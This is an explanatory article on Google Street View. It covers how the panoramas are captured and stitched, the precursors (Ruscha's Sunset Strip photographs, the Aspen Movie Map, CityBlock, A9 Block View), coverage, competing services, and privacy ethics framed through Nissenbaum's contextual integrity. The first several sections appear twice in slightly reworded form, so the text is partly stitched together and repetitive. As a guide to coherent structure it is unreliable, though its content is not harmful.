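# Google Street View and the ethics of street-level imagery: history, privacy and use in AI

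## What is street-level imagery, and how did it spread?

Street-level imagery consists of photographs that companies, public agencies and volunteers take while travelling along streets, each tied to a position on a map. The best-known collection is Google Street View, which opened in May 2007 as a feature of Google Maps. A user picks a point on the map and sees a panorama, a 360-degree image that software has assembled from overlapping photographs taken at one spot. The user can then turn around, zoom in on a doorway, or move to the next panorama a few metres down the road. Apple, Baidu, Meta and several volunteer projects run comparable services, but only Google's is called Street View.

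Most people use street-level imagery to see a place before they go there, such as a restaurant, a flat to rent or a new friend's house. Researchers also use it to estimate incomes and votes, and Google uses it to correct its maps and train generative AI. How much these uses should concern people depends partly on what the car records, how long the company keeps it and who owns the result.

### How a street becomes a panorama

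Most Street View pictures come from a car with a camera system on its roof. For alleys, footpaths and places like Machu Picchu, Google uses the Trekker, a portable version that a person carries as a backpack or mounts on a snowmobile or motorbike, according to Google's *Discover when, where, and how we collect 360 imagery*. Google considers the weather and how many people live in an area when deciding when and where to drive, and it publishes a rough list of the districts it plans to visit.

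The camera system is a cluster of small, outward-facing cameras, which engineers call a rosette. *Seamless Google Street View Panoramas* (Krainin and Liu, 2017) describes one with 15 cameras. The whole cluster usually fires every nine to fifteen feet, according to the Computer History Museum in California, which ran an exhibition on Street View in 2012 and 2013. The sensors record a picture one row at a time, so the car moves slightly between the first row and the last, which distorts the image. On the rosettes Google built around 2010, engineers mounted each camera in portrait orientation so that the rows sweep along the direction of travel. Nearby objects are still distorted, but they come out slightly too thin instead of slanted, which looks less odd.

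While the cameras take pictures, a GPS receiver and sensors for speed and direction track the car's position. Software combines their signals to reconstruct the route, because GPS is unreliable between tall buildings and small errors in speed and direction add up over a long drive. The software then fits the route to a map of known roads. Klingner (2013), in *Street View Motion from Structure from Motion*, added a further correction that uses the photographs themselves. A feature such as the corner of a shop sign appears in several pictures from slightly different angles, which constrains where the cameras must have been. Klingner tracked 404 billion such features and cut the remaining position error by more than 85% in the densest cities.

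Lasers on the car measure distance, so a drive records the shape of the street as well as its appearance. A laser pulse bounces off a wall, and the time it takes to return shows how far away the wall is. Google combines many such readings into a coarse 3D model of the street. It routinely uses the model to choose which panorama best shows something a user clicks on far down the road.

Software then has to join the slightly overlapping pictures from neighbouring cameras without a visible seam. This is hard because the cameras sit a little apart, so a nearby lamp post appears in a slightly different place against the background in each picture. Krainin and Liu's method first finds which pixels show the same thing in each pair of overlapping pictures. It then bends all the pictures slightly, at the same time, so that the matching pixels line up across the whole panorama. The overlaps cover only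 a small part of each picture, so many different bends would line up the pixels, and the method has to favour smooth ones to keep buildings from looking wavy. Krainin and Liu report that Google was using the new method to stitch new panoramas and restitch existing ones. Google could restitch the existing ones only because it had kept the separate photographs, though they don't mention whether these were raw or blurred.

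Before publication, software searches the pictures for faces and number plates and blurs the ones it finds. It also cuts each panorama into tiles at several zoom levels, so that a phone downloads only the part its owner is looking at. Processing takes months, and Google's imagery policy warns that images may be a few months to a few years old. Street View therefore can't be used to watch somebody in real time. The delay also means that a person the car photographed at a bad moment can't find out until the picture is public.

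### Personal data and model training

Some of what the car records is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about a person who has been identified or could be, either directly or by combining it with other facts. A sharp photograph of a face is personal data, and so is a number plate, because a registry links it to a keeper. Blurring the face may not be enough to prevent identification, because a neighbour can still recognise a woman from her dog, her coat and the gate she is opening, and the map position gives her address. Information can be personal data even if every passer-by could see it. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, meaning information from which nobody could reasonably be expected to work out who the person is, so a company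 has a strong reason to claim that its blurring works.

Training a model on images means using them to set the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At first these numbers give useless results. A program feeds in a picture and has the model produce something the developer already has, such as the label "tree" for a patch of pixels, or the clean version of a picture to which the program has added random speckle. The program measures how far the output is from the right answer and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions over enough pictures, the model does fairly well on pictures that were not in the training set. The finished model consists of the parameters, not the photographs, although researchers have extracted near-copies of a few training pictures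 from some image generators. Deleting a photograph from the archive later does not change the parameters it helped set. In prompting, by contrast, somebody gives a finished model a photograph to work from for one output, and the parameters stay the same. Google uses Street View images for both training and prompting.

### Streets on film before Google

People began filming streets from vehicles almost as soon as they had film cameras. In April 1906 the filmmaker Earl Miles fixed a movie camera to the front of a San Francisco trolley and recorded the ride down Market Street to the Ferry Building. Less than a week later, the earthquake and fire destroyed most of what he had filmed, as well as his own offices. The film survived because it had left for New York the night before the quake. Miles had advertised it for sale in a film magazine. The Computer History Museum, which tells the story,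 values it as a glimpse of a lost city, a use nobody had in mind when he filmed it.

The artist Ed Ruscha came closer to the modern method. Around the end of 1964 or the start of 1965, he had the idea of photographing every building on the Sunset Strip, a 1.6-mile commercial stretch of Sunset Boulevard in Los Angeles. *Ed Ruscha's Streets of Los Angeles*, by Gilbert and Quick, describes how his method developed. His friend Jerry McMillan first photographed the Strip on foot, with a hand-wound camera that held twelve exposures. The angles and perspectives were inconsistent, and Ruscha called the shoot "a fiasco". His team then pointed a 35mm Nikon with motorized film advance out of the window of a moving vehicle. By June 1966 they could photograph both sides of the Strip in one Sunday. Ruscha pasted the pictures into two continuous strips and published them that September as *Every Building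 on the Sunset Strip*, a book whose single folded page opens to about 27 feet.

The project resembles Street View in several ways. Ruscha wanted a uniform record, so he gave up choosing the moment and angle of each photograph. He also left some frames out of the book and retouched others to make a building more or less prominent. He and his team photographed Sunset again in 1973, from 6:30 a.m. to 5 p.m., on 36 rolls of film, and then moved on to other streets. Gilbert and Quick count over a hundred shoots and more than 900,000 images, and they write that the team gathered most of them with no specific project in mind. The Getty Research Institute now holds about 740,000 of the images as a research archive of the city.

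Ruscha's readers could see the street only in the order he had printed it. The Aspen Movie Map, a project led by Andrew Lippman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), removed that limit. The team began filming in 1978 with four 16mm cameras mounted on a car's roof, facing front, back and both sides. They towed a bicycle wheel behind the car to measure distance, so that the cameras took a frame every ten feet. They drove down the middle of every street in Aspen, Colorado, filming only between ten in the morning and two in the afternoon to keep the light even. They put the pictures on a laserdisc, an early optical disc, and built a database that matched each frame to the street plan. A viewer at a touchscreen could choose a direction, turn at a junction, switch the season, or touch a building to look inside it, and the computer displayed the matching frame.

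The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the Movie Map as a way to let soldiers get to know a place before they went there. The inspiration was the 1976 Israeli raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda, which commandos had rehearsed on a mock-up. The Computer History Museum credits the Movie Map with essentially all the features of later street-view services, including navigation buttons and a link to a flat map. But every installation needed its own expensive equipment and discs, which made it hard to reach many people. Apart from a short burst of interest in computer panoramas in the 1990s, the idea was confined to artists' projects and tourist displays until fast internet connections became common.

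### CityBlock, Amazon, Microsoft and the launch of 2007

Street View's history starts with Larry Page, one of Google's two founders, driving around the San Francisco Bay Area and filming buildings from his car. Ambivalent Engineer's *Early Days on Street View* (2014), a memoir by an engineer who joined the camera team in 2006, dates this to 2001, while the Computer History Museum dates Page's interest to 2003. According to the memoir, Page filmed the buildings because Google had no way to index most of the things people deal with every day. He showed the video to Marc Levoy, a professor at Stanford University, and found him funding for what became the CityBlock project.

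CityBlock was originally intended to produce long strip images of streets rather than panoramas. Stanford's *Light fields and computational photography* shows a doctoral student in a pickup truck with a video camera pointed sideways at the buildings. The researchers assembled the video into strips whose viewpoint moves along the street, so a viewer sees each shopfront more or less head on. *Multiperspective Imaging for Automated Urban Imaging* describes one strip that covered about ten city blocks and was more than 300,000 pixels wide. Such strips are compact and need no special software to view, but they are distorted, because no real eye could see the street that way.

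Amazon was the first to release street-level imagery to the public. Its search subsidiary A9.com sent out trucks with digital cameras and GPS receivers, and in January 2005 it published the images in an online business directory under the name Block View. Amazon's *A9.com Transforms Traditional Yellow Pages with More Than 20 Million Images* announced coverage of more than ten US cities. By August the collection had grown to 35 million images. Microsoft followed on 28 February 2006 with a trial version covering Seattle and San Francisco. Microsoft's *Virtual Earth Technology Preview* (2006) described it as an unfinished product, released early to gather comments. Both services appeared more than a year before Google's.

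Amazon closed Block View in September 2006. Ambivalent Engineer blames the lack of an overhead map, without which users could hardly find their way around. But a year earlier, Amazon's *A9.com Maps combines state-of-the-art mapping features with 35 million Block View images* described such a map, where users could click anywhere to see pictures of places nearby, so this can't be the whole explanation. Given what later kept Google going, cost and the lack of a second customer for the pictures seem to me at least as likely to be the reasons.

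## What is street-level imagery, and how did it spread?

Street-level imagery consists of photographs taken along streets and linked to their positions on a map. Companies, public agencies and volunteers collect it by travelling the streets with cameras. The best-known collection is Google Street View, which opened in May 2007 as a feature of Google Maps. A user picks a point on the map and sees a panorama, a 360-degree image that software has assembled from several overlapping photographs taken at one spot. The user can then turn around, zoom in on a doorway, or move to the next panorama a few metres down the road. Apple, Baidu, Meta and several volunteer projects run comparable services, but the name Street View refers only to Google's.

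Most people use street-level imagery to see a place before they go there, such as a restaurant, a flat to rent or a new friend's house. Researchers also use it to estimate incomes and votes, and Google uses it to correct its maps and train generative AI. How much these uses should bother anyone depends partly on what the car records, how long the company keeps it and who owns the result.

### How a street becomes a panorama

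Most Street View pictures come from a car with a camera system on its roof. For narrow streets and places like Machu Picchu, Google uses the Trekker, a portable version that a person carries as a backpack or fixes to a snowmobile or motorbike, according to its *Discover when, where, and how we collect 360 imagery*. Google decides when and where to drive based on the weather and how many people live in an area, and it publishes a rough list of the districts it plans to visit.

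The camera system is a cluster of small cameras pointing outward, which engineers call a rosette. *Seamless Google Street View Panoramas* (Krainin and Liu, 2017) describes one with 15 cameras. The cluster usually fires every nine to fifteen feet, according to the Computer History Museum in California, which ran an exhibition on Street View in 2012 and 2013. The sensors record a picture one row at a time, so the car moves slightly between the first row and the last, which distorts the image. In the camera systems Google built around 2010, engineers mounted each camera in portrait orientation so that the rows sweep along the direction of travel. Nearby objects are still distorted, but they come out slightly too thin instead of slanted, which looks less odd.

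As the cameras take pictures, a GPS receiver and sensors for speed and direction track the car's position. Software combines their signals to reconstruct the route, because GPS is unreliable between tall buildings and small errors in speed and direction add up over a long drive. The software then fits the route to a map of known roads. Klingner (2013), in *Street View Motion from Structure from Motion*, added a further correction that uses the photographs. The corner of a shop sign, for example, appears in several pictures from slightly different angles, which limit where the cameras could have been. Klingner tracked 404 billion such features and cut the position error by more than 85% in the densest cities.

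Lasers on the car measure the distance to surfaces such as walls by bouncing pulses off them, and Google combines many of these readings into a coarse 3D model of the street. Each drive therefore records the street's shape as well as its appearance. When a user clicks on something far down the road, the model determines which panorama will show it best.

Software then stitches together the slightly overlapping pictures from neighbouring cameras, ideally without a visible seam. This is hard because the cameras sit a little apart, so a nearby lamp post appears in a slightly different place against the background in each picture. Krainin and Liu's method first finds which pixels show the same thing in each pair of overlapping pictures. It then bends all the pictures a little, at the same time, so that the matching pixels line up across the whole panorama. Because the overlaps cover only a small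 part of each picture, many different bends would line up the pixels, and the method has to favour smooth ones to keep buildings from looking wavy. Krainin and Liu report that Google was using the new method to restitch existing panoramas as well as to stitch new ones. Google could restitch old panoramas only because it had kept the separate photographs, though Krainin and Liu don't mention whether it kept them in raw or blurred form.

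Before publication, software searches the pictures for faces and number plates and blurs the ones it finds. It also cuts each panorama into tiles at several zoom levels, so that a phone downloads only the part the user is looking at. Processing takes months, and Google's imagery policy warns that the pictures users see may be a few months to a few years old. This delay makes Street View useless for watching someone in real time, but it also means that a person photographed at a bad moment is unlikely to find out until the picture is public.

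### Personal data and model training

Some of what the car records counts as personal data under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, has applied since May 2018 and covers any information about a person who has been or could be identified, whether directly or by combining it with other facts. A sharp photograph of a face qualifies, as does a number plate, because a registry links it to a keeper. A person may still be identifiable after their face is blurred. A neighbour can recognise a woman from her dog, her coat and the gate she is opening, and the map position supplies the address. Information may be personal data even if every passer-by could see it. If nobody has a reasonably likely way of working out who the person is, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it, so companies have a strong reason to show that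 their blurring works.

Training a model on images means using them to set the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer starts with numbers that give useless results. A program feeds the model a picture and compares the output with a known right answer, such as the label "tree" for a patch of pixels, or the clean version of a picture to which the program has added random noise. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough repetitions over enough pictures, the model does tolerably well on pictures that were not in the training set. The finished model consists of these numbers rather than a collection of the photographs, although researchers have extracted near-copies of a few training pictures from some image generators. Deleting a photograph from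 the archive later does not change the parameters it helped to set. Prompting a finished model with a photograph uses it for one output and leaves the parameters unchanged. Google uses Street View images for both training and prompting.

### Streets on film before Google

People began filming streets from vehicles almost as soon as they had film cameras. In April 1906 a filmmaker named Earl Miles fixed a movie camera to the front of a San Francisco trolley and recorded the ride down Market Street to the Ferry Building. Less than a week later, the earthquake and fire destroyed most of what he had filmed. Miles had advertised the film for sale in a film magazine, and it survived because it had left for New York the night before the quake. The Computer History Museum values it as a glimpse of a lost city, a use nobody intended when it was made.

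The artist Ed Ruscha came closer to the modern method. Around the end of 1964 or the start of 1965, he had the idea of photographing every building on the Sunset Strip, a 1.6-mile commercial stretch of Sunset Boulevard in Los Angeles. Gilbert and Quick describe how his method developed in *Ed Ruscha’s Streets of Los Angeles*. Ruscha's friend Jerry McMillan first photographed the Strip on foot, with a hand-wound camera that held twelve exposures. The angles and perspectives were inconsistent, and Ruscha called the shoot "a fiasco". His team then pointed a 35mm Nikon with a motorized film advance out of the window of a moving vehicle. By June 1966 they could photograph both sides of the Strip in a single Sunday. Ruscha pasted the pictures together and published them that September as *Every Building on the Sunset Strip*, a book with one folded page that opens to about 27 feet.

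Much of this resembles Street View. Ruscha wanted a uniform record, so he gave up the photographer's choice of moment and angle. He also edited, leaving out some frames and retouching others to make a building more or less prominent. In 1973 he and his team photographed Sunset again, from 6:30 a.m. to 5 p.m., on 36 rolls of film, and then moved on to other streets. Gilbert and Quick count more than 100 shoots and 900,000 images, and write that the team took most of the images with no specific project in mind. The Getty Research Institute now holds an archive of about 740,000 of them.

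Ruscha's readers could see the street only in the order he had printed it, but the Aspen Movie Map let viewers choose their own route. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by Andrew Lippman, began filming it in 1978. The team mounted four 16mm film cameras on a car's roof and towed a bicycle wheel to measure distance, so that the cameras took a frame every ten feet. They drove down the middle of every street in Aspen, Colorado, filming only between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. to keep the light even. They put the pictures on a laserdisc, an early optical disc, and built a database that matched each frame to the street plan. A viewer at a touchscreen could choose a direction, turn at a junction, switch the season, or touch a building to look inside it, and the computer fetched the right frame.

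The US Defense Department's research agency funded the Movie Map as a way to let soldiers get to know a place before they went there. The inspiration was the 1976 Israeli raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda, which commandos had rehearsed on a mock-up. The Computer History Museum credits the project with basically all the features of later street-view services, including the navigation buttons and the link to a flat map. But every installation needed its own expensive equipment and discs, so there was no cheap way to reach people. Apart from a short burst of interest in computer panoramas in the 1990s, the idea stayed with artists and tourist displays until the 2000s.

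### CityBlock, Amazon, Microsoft and the launch of 2007

Street View began when Larry Page, one of Google's two founders, drove around the San Francisco Bay Area filming buildings from his car. Ambivalent Engineer's *Early Days on Street View* (2014), a memoir by an engineer who joined the camera team in 2006, dates this to 2001, while the Computer History Museum dates Page's interest to 2003. According to the memoir, Page did it because Google had no way to index most of the things that people deal with every day. He showed the video to Marc Levoy, a professor at Stanford University, and found him some money for what became the CityBlock project.

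CityBlock set out to make long strip images of streets rather than 360-degree panoramas. Stanford's *Light fields and computational photography* shows a doctoral student in a pickup truck with a video camera pointed sideways at the buildings. The researchers combined such footage into strips in which the viewpoint moves along the street. One strip, which *Multiperspective Imaging for Automated Urban Imaging* describes, covered about ten city blocks and was more than 300,000 pixels wide. The strips are compact and need no special software to view, but they are distorted, because nobody standing in the street could see the buildings that way.

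Amazon released street-level imagery to the public before Microsoft or Google. Its search subsidiary, A9.com, sent out trucks with digital cameras and GPS receivers, and in January 2005 it published the images in an online business directory under the name Block View. Amazon's *A9.com Transforms Traditional Yellow Pages with More Than 20 Million Images* announced coverage of more than ten US cities. By August the collection had 35 million images. Microsoft followed on 28 February 2006 with a trial version covering Seattle and San Francisco, which its *Virtual Earth Technology Preview* (2006) described as an unfinished product released early to gather comments. Google's service came more than a year later.

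Amazon closed Block View in September 2006. Ambivalent Engineer writes that it had no overhead map, so users could hardly find their way around. That can't be the whole explanation, because a year before the closure, Amazon's *A9.com Maps combines state-of-the-art mapping features with 35 million Block View images* described an overhead map that users could click anywhere to see pictures of places nearby. Perhaps no other part of Amazon had a use for the pictures. This is a guess, but it fits the reasons Google later kept its own project running.

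Google first planned to drive everywhere once. The team expected driving to be the main expense, so it built a van to capture everything it might need. The van had laser scanners, two high-speed video cameras for Stanford-style strips, a ring of eight high-resolution cameras, twenty hard drives and an alternator from a fire truck. Much of it worked badly. The strips were awkward to use, and the project came to centre on the ring of cameras, which had been included as a backup. Those cameras' images smeared whenever the sun was in the frame. VueTool, a small company of former Stanford students under the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, had bolted an off-the-shelf camera and three laser scanners to a light roof rack. The team accepted much lower resolution and had the system on the road within months. Google bought VueTool in early 2007 and moved most of its own people onto that design.

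Street View opened on 25 May 2007 in San Francisco, New York, Las Vegas, Denver and Miami. The launch pictures came partly from Google's van and partly from a contractor, Immersive Media. The Computer History Museum counts four launch cities, possibly because Immersive Media photographed four of the five. Similar services were starting at about the same time, including City8 in China, Everyscape in the US and Location View in Japan.

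Google set itself apart the following year, when Thrun and several of the VueTool people pointed out that it now had everything it needed to build its own database of the world's roads. It had been licensing that data at great expense from firms such as TeleAtlas. Google took up the idea under the name Ground Truth, which gave the Street View team an internal customer that wanted pictures of the entire world quickly. Ambivalent Engineer contrasts this with Microsoft, whose camera cars, as far as he knew, were not used to build a road database and so had no revenue to support them. Google first took its pictures for people to look at, rather than to make a map. Reading street names, house numbers and shop signs off them was a second use, and by 2008 it was a large part of the reason for taking more.

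### From five cities to seven continents

Street View first expanded beyond the United States in July 2008, covering the route of that summer's Tour de France and a small part of Italy. A month later Google published much of urban Australia at once. Ambivalent Engineer recalls that at one point something like a few percent of the Australian population were using it, and that the traffic broke other parts of Google Maps, including the help button. His theory is that people who found their own house told a few friends, and that the news could spread through the whole network if, on average, more than one of those friends then found their own house too. He thinks Australia was the first launch big enough for this to happen. This suggests that much of the early interest was in looking at one's own home.

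Until 2009 all Street View imagery came from public places. That August Google (2009) announced a partner programme for private sites such as race tracks, universities and amusement parks, and a camera tricycle, the trike, for places where a car doesn't fit. In 2010 Antarctica became the last continent to get coverage. The same year Google temporarily stopped its cars because they had been recording data from Wi-Fi networks, and the service ran into trouble with the authorities in several countries. From 2012 anyone with a suitable phone could add their own panoramas, which belong to the person who made them.

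Street View equipment has become smaller as the archive has grown. *Street View turns 15 with a new camera and fresh features* (Russell, 2022) describes a camera that weighs less than 15 pounds, fits any vehicle with a roof rack and needs only a phone to operate. Partner organisations can now collect imagery that once required a special van.

Google keeps Street View images after replacing them with newer ones. Since April 2014, users have been able to view the earlier images, which in some places go back to 2007, through a function Google calls Time Machine. Before that, new images replaced the old ones on the public map. Having a series of images of the same street makes it possible to measure how a neighbourhood has changed. It also means that a passer-by can remain in public view after Google photographs the street again.

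### Who takes the pictures, and who may use them

Google's competitors differ from it mainly in who takes the pictures and what happens to the files. Apple added Look Around, its equivalent of Street View, to Apple Maps in 2019. In mainland China, where Google has covered only some landmarks, Baidu offers panoramas in its own maps. Mapillary, a Swedish start-up that Meta bought in 2020, collects pictures that people take with phones and action cameras. KartaView, which belongs to the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab, works in a similar way. Panoramax is a French initiative of the national mapping agency, IGN, and the local community of OpenStreetMap, the free map that volunteers edit. Hivemapper and Nexar gather pictures from ordinary drivers' dashboard cameras.

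| Collection | Who captures | Who owns the images | Who may reuse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Street View | Google's cars and Trekkers; people and businesses who upload panoramas | Google; uploaders own their own | Anyone may view; developers may display images through Google's paid interface; Google's terms forbid bulk copying |
| Apple Look Around | Apple's cars and backpack carriers | Apple | Anyone may view in Apple Maps; developers may embed views in apps; no open licence |
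| Baidu panoramas | Baidu's cars | Baidu | Anyone may view in Baidu Maps; developers on Baidu's terms |
| Mapillary (Meta) | Volunteers, companies and public agencies | Contributors, who license the images to Mapillary | Anyone, under an open licence |
| KartaView (Grab) | Volunteers and drivers | Contributors, who license the images to KartaView | Anyone, under an open licence |
| Panoramax | Public bodies and volunteers, mostly in France | Contributors | Anyone, under the open licence of the server that holds the image |
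| Dashcam networks (Hivemapper, Nexar) | Drivers with dashboard cameras | Depends on the terms each driver accepts | Mostly paying customers |

Mapillary and KartaView publish their images under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them, even for profit, as long as they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. A researcher can therefore download images of a whole city without asking permission, but neither the volunteers who took them nor Meta can easily withdraw them. People who object to Google's power over its archive do not always notice that open licensing, though good for science, gives up control of the images altogether. The people photographed own none of the images under any of the arrangements in the table.

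Providers also differ in what they do with the original, unblurred images. *Updating our Street Level Image Privacy Blurring* (2020) announced that Mapillary would stop keeping unblurred copies. Mapillary had kept them for up to six months to train its blurring software on past failures and to let contributors unblur areas in their own pictures. Without these copies the blurring is harder to improve, but there is no store of clear faces for anyone to demand, steal or put to a new use.

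### How much there is, and where it stops

Google's current figure is more than 280 billion images from 110 countries and all seven continents, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model* (May 2026). *3 imagery updates to Google Earth and Maps* (Marquardt, 2024) gave the same image count in September 2024, and Dan Meyer, a product marketing manager at Google, repeated it in 2026 in connection with a product that draws business data from the archive. Russell's figure in May 2022 was 220 billion. The archive grew by 60 billion images in a little over two years and has presumably kept growing since, so 280 billion is best read as a minimum.

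Google does not define "image" in these announcements, but it most likely means a single photograph, and a panorama can take fifteen of those. It must mean something smaller than a finished panorama, because 280 billion panoramas, one every twelve feet or so, would stretch for more than 600 million miles, and the world has only about 50 million miles of road. Google's figure for distance, more than 10 million miles, dates from 2017.

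Country counts also hide gaps in coverage. Google has photographed landmarks but not ordinary streets in Egypt, Pakistan and mainland China. Only about a quarter of Africa's 54 countries have regular street coverage. Georgia got its first street coverage in June 2026, nineteen years after Street View launched (Nield, 2026, *I spent hours traveling around Google Street View's first photos of Georgia*). Law and politics explain some of the gaps, including the long interruptions in Germany and India. Others are probably due to money and terrain.

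Street View's coverage is as uneven in time as it is in space. Google considers population density when it plans its drives, so a city centre may have a dozen dated panoramas of the same corner while a village has only one, taken several years ago. A researcher who compares the two is comparing different years as well as different places.

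## Why object to pictures of what any passer-by can see?

When people complained about Street View in the summer of 2007, Google replied that its pictures show only what anybody in the street could see. The service's help page, *Privacy*, calls the imagery "no different from what you might see driving or walking down the street". In *Street View and Privacy*, published that September, Google's privacy counsel appealed to an American tradition that people don't expect the same privacy in public spaces as at home, and added that this tradition also protects journalists (Fleischer, 2007). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, agreed in *I Spy a Luddite* (2008), which compared the cameras to an average person looking out of a car window.

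This defence works only if the pictures show no more than a person in the street could have seen, publishing a picture of somebody is no worse for them than looking at them, and people who go outdoors give up any say over what others do with their image. Fleischer himself accepted that people in some countries keep more of a say than Americans do, and that Google would have to hide faces and number plates there.

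### What the camera adds to a glance

Street View pictures show little that a pedestrian could not see, and most of the exceptions come from the height of the camera. It sits on a pole above the car's roof, so it can photograph over hedges and walls that people put up to block the view. After privacy complaints in Japan, Google lowered its cameras there to about two metres in 2009 and promised to photograph the same streets again. Kelley (2008) adds in a law review article, *A Computer with a View*, that users could zoom in on goods on a shop's shelves or pan up a fifty-storey building.

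How much the camera's height matters depends on what people ordinarily see. In a 1989 case about a police helicopter, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the US Supreme Court asked whether the public regularly travels at that altitude. By that test, a camera with a bus passenger's view over a hedge is unobjectionable on a bus route, but not in a cul-de-sac, where hardly anyone looks down into the gardens. A shorter pole would easily meet this objection.

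Publishing a picture seems worse than just looking. The day after the launch, Mary Kalin-Casey of Oakland looked up her own address and saw her cat by the window of her second-floor apartment. Kelley reports that some people sympathised, while others called her paranoid or a "deluded cat fancier". A neighbour could have seen the same cat from the street, but would probably have soon forgotten it. Users soon found people as well: a woman entering a portable HIV testing centre, men going into strip clubs, a group praying on the pavement, a woman whose underwear showed as she got into a car. Readers of a Wired blog voted for the best finds, and by late 2008 Kelley could count at least ten websites that collected and ranked them.

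A still picture also leaves out what happened next. Planetizen's *Is Google's 'Street View' Watching You?* quotes the caption of a popular image of a man climbing the front gate of an apartment building in San Francisco: "Is he breaking in or has he just locked himself out?" Anybody standing there would have known within a minute. Kelley lists what may be the same picture among apparent crimes.

Google offered to take down pictures on request, but this doesn't delete copies already made. Kelley found a magazine article that still linked to two pictures after Google had removed them. The worst harm she describes came from a photograph unrelated to Street View. Somebody photographed a South Korean woman who refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, bloggers identified her, and the harassment drove her out of college. People came to recognise her by the dog and the kind of purse she carried.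 Kelley describes no Street View case nearly as bad, and she writes that Americans received the service rather warmly, with one lawsuit and mild protest.

A passer-by also has to be there, whereas a user of the archive can start with an address and look at the house from another continent. This matters a good deal for homes but less for pedestrians, because nobody can type a name into Street View and get a list of the streets where that person was walking. But in *Protecting Privacy on Google Street View*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California that June, Ozer (2007) pointed out that Google already had face recognition for photo search, so the privacy implications would grow.

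Another objection is that people get little warning. The artist Jon Rafman, in *The Nine Eyes of Google Street View*, describes the car as never hiding its presence but never announcing its arrival. Google's published list of districts is too rough to tell people when the car will pass. Someone who spots the car still can't see who will look at the picture months later, whereas she could see a nosy pedestrian and stare back.

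Kevin Bankston, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, learned how hard it was to object to a picture after it was published. Amazon's street pictures had once shown him smoking outside his office, a habit he was hiding from his family, and in 2007 Street View photographed him on his way to work. When he tested the removal procedure, Google asked for his legal name, his email address, a sworn statement and a copy of his photo ID. He would have had to give Google far more personal information than the picture revealed. Wired published Google's letter, and within hours Google dropped most of these demands.

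### Privacy in public

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had been working on this problem for a decade when Street View opened. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), she argued that people still have a privacy interest in what they do in front of others. She called this "privacy in public" and said that most theories of privacy denied or overlooked it because they tied privacy to the home, intimate facts and protection from the government.

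She spent much of the paper on an objection she called the "knock-down" argument. If you walk downtown in a red sweater, you have shown it to everybody, so you can't then ask people to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it. That would restrict their freedom for the sake of a fact that nobody considers sensitive. Google's defence is more or less this argument applied to photographs.

Nissenbaum accepts that nobody has a right not to be seen on a crowded street, but she questions what people agree to by being there. Supermarket shoppers expect other shoppers to see what is in their carts. That doesn't mean they have agreed to let a company record the contents, sell the record and combine it with others to predict what they will do. The knock-down argument depends on the assumption that people who consent to being seen also consent to these uses.

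Observations that reveal little separately can reveal a lot when combined. In an example Nissenbaum borrows from the computer scientist Larry Hunter, looking out of your window is harmless, but if you and all your neighbours wrote down everything you saw and pooled the notes, you would have a detailed profile of everyone on the street. Poor memory, politeness and inconvenience used to prevent this, so philosophers had little reason to worry about it.

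For pedestrians, Street View is a weak version of Hunter's notebook, because the car comes by once every few years, too rarely to reveal anybody's habits. The comparison is closer for houses, since Google keeps older images, which can show the same front door, the car in the drive and the state of the roof over the years.

Nissenbaum suggests that the law could let people show something in public without giving up control over it, as it already does with patents and copyright. An author, for example, can publish a book without letting everyone reprint it. Google relies on the same distinction when it lets anyone look at Street View but forbids bulk copying in its terms of service. So it can hardly claim, as a general principle, that people have no say over the further use of what they show in public. The comparison is limited, since an author has made something and a pedestrian has only walked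 past, but it does answer the objection that such a rule would be unworkable.

### A woman leaves a clinic

Still, a rule that gave everyone control over every picture they appear in would make street photography close to impossible. Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity as a way to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. Information about people always moves within some setting, such as a friendship, a bank or a hospital, and each setting has norms about who may learn what. In her account, privacy is breached only when those norms are, so it is not the same as secrecy. A patient who tells her doctor about a rash has lost no privacy, but she would if the doctor told her employer.

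Nissenbaum (2019) sets out the later form of the theory in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. Judging a flow of information requires specifying five things: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. She calls these terms the transmission principle, and examples include consent, confidentiality, payment and legal compulsion.

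In June 2007 SpaceDaily carried a news agency report that people who ran drug, alcohol and sexual health clinics were worried about the stigma for clients who appeared in Street View. Suppose a Street View car photographs a woman leaving one of these clinics, and Google publishes the picture without blurring it.

| | On the pavement | On Street View |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
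| Sender | The woman herself, by walking out of the door | Google |
| Recipient | A few strangers, perhaps an acquaintance | Anyone with an internet connection, including her employer |
| Type of information | What she looks like and which door she used | The same, plus an address and an approximate date |
| Terms of transmission | In passing; she can see who is looking, and nobody keeps a record | Without notice; she can't see who is looking, and the picture stays up |

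Google's defence covers the type of information, which has hardly changed, but not the sender, the recipient or the terms on which it is shared, which all have. Nissenbaum notes in particular that a camera takes away reciprocity. She uses Street View as an example, arguing that a Google car capturing your home differs from a passer-by looking at it or even photographing it.

A departure from the norms is only a warning sign, since otherwise the theory would forbid anything new. The next step is to compare the old practice with the new one by asking whose interests each serves, how it affects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it helps or harms the purposes of the setting. The last question decides the clinic case, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's. If the same woman were photographed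 leaving a bakery, the same rows of the table would change, but customers would not stay away for fear of being photographed. Her interest in staying out of the picture would be small, and the usefulness of the map might well outweigh it.

A viewer can infer a diagnosis from a picture of somebody at a clinic door, though the picture shows only the person and the door. Nissenbaum argues that in such cases the norms for the inferred fact should also govern the raw facts, so the picture deserves treatment closer to that of a medical record. Google is better placed than most to act on this because its own map labels the clinics.

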